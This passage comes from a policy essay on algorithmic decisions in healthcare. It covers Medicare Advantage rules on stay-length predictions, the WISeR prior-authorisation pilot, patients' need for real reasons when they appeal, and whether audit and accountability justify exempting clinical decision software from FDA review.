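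Medicare's rules have become stricter since the events in the lawsuit. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical need on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and doctors' recommendations. Before an insurer issues a refusal on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable professional must review it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare stated in guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but cannot end payment based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient.

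Review by a professional protects patients only if the professional is willing and able to disagree with the algorithm. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. These figures are second-hand and cover the first three months. They don't show that clinicians were good at catching errors, because the AI may have referred uncertain cases to them. But they suggest that reviewers can change many outcomes when the process allows them to.

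### What reasons do for the person affected

Suppose an insurer tells an 84-year-old woman that it will stop paying for her nursing home on Friday because patients like her usually leave after 17 days. She can't dispute how long other patients stayed. But if the insurer's reason is that she can now walk to the bathroom without help, her daughter can disprove it by asking the physiotherapist for yesterday's notes, which record that two people had to support her.

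Medicare gives her some of what she needs. The insurer has to warn her, normally at least two days before it stops paying, and she can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision. Once she appeals, the insurer must send her a detailed explanation with the facts of her case and the coverage rule it applied. She therefore has to decide whether to appeal before she sees the full reasons, which is hard for someone who is ill and may have only a day to decide.

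Unlike a professional who checks the advice, she needs the real reason for the decision. If the insurer chose Friday because of the algorithm and later added the sentence about walking, she could disprove that sentence and the insurer could refuse her again a week later, giving a different reason.

### Do audit, appeal and accountability justify the rules?

Regulators can reasonably reply that explanations were always meant to do more than catch errors at the bedside. Patients can use them to appeal decisions, hospitals to find faults that no single doctor would notice, and courts to decide who was responsible.

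The argument about audit is persuasive. Suppose a dosing tool ignores kidney results and so recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in 200. A doctor who prescribes the drug to 40 patients a year would see about one such case every five years. A hospital that makes 4,000 such prescriptions a year would have about 20 cases, and its safety team could find them by searching for prescriptions where the tool's reasons did not mention kidney function. The team also has time to compare cases, so one persuasive rationale is less likely to mislead it.

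However, audits need records more than well-written reasons. Even if the tool gave no explanations, the team could find the same fault by comparing its doses with patients' kidney results. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Those records would also show whether clinicians were really checking the advice.

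These purposes support a duty to disclose reasons and keep records, but they are a much weaker argument for exempting software from FDA review. An audit happens after patients have received the advice, and people appeal only if they know there is something to appeal. The Act exempts software on the ground that a clinician can judge each recommendation for herself before it reaches the patient, and the experiments cast more doubt on that claim than on any other.

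Accountability can also work against the clinician. If a developer can show that its software displayed the basis for a wrong dose, it may argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. That argument would be fair if she could have caught it in a minute by opening the blood results, but much less fair if she had ten minutes for the whole appointment and the screen showed her 50 facts and a confidently worded summary.
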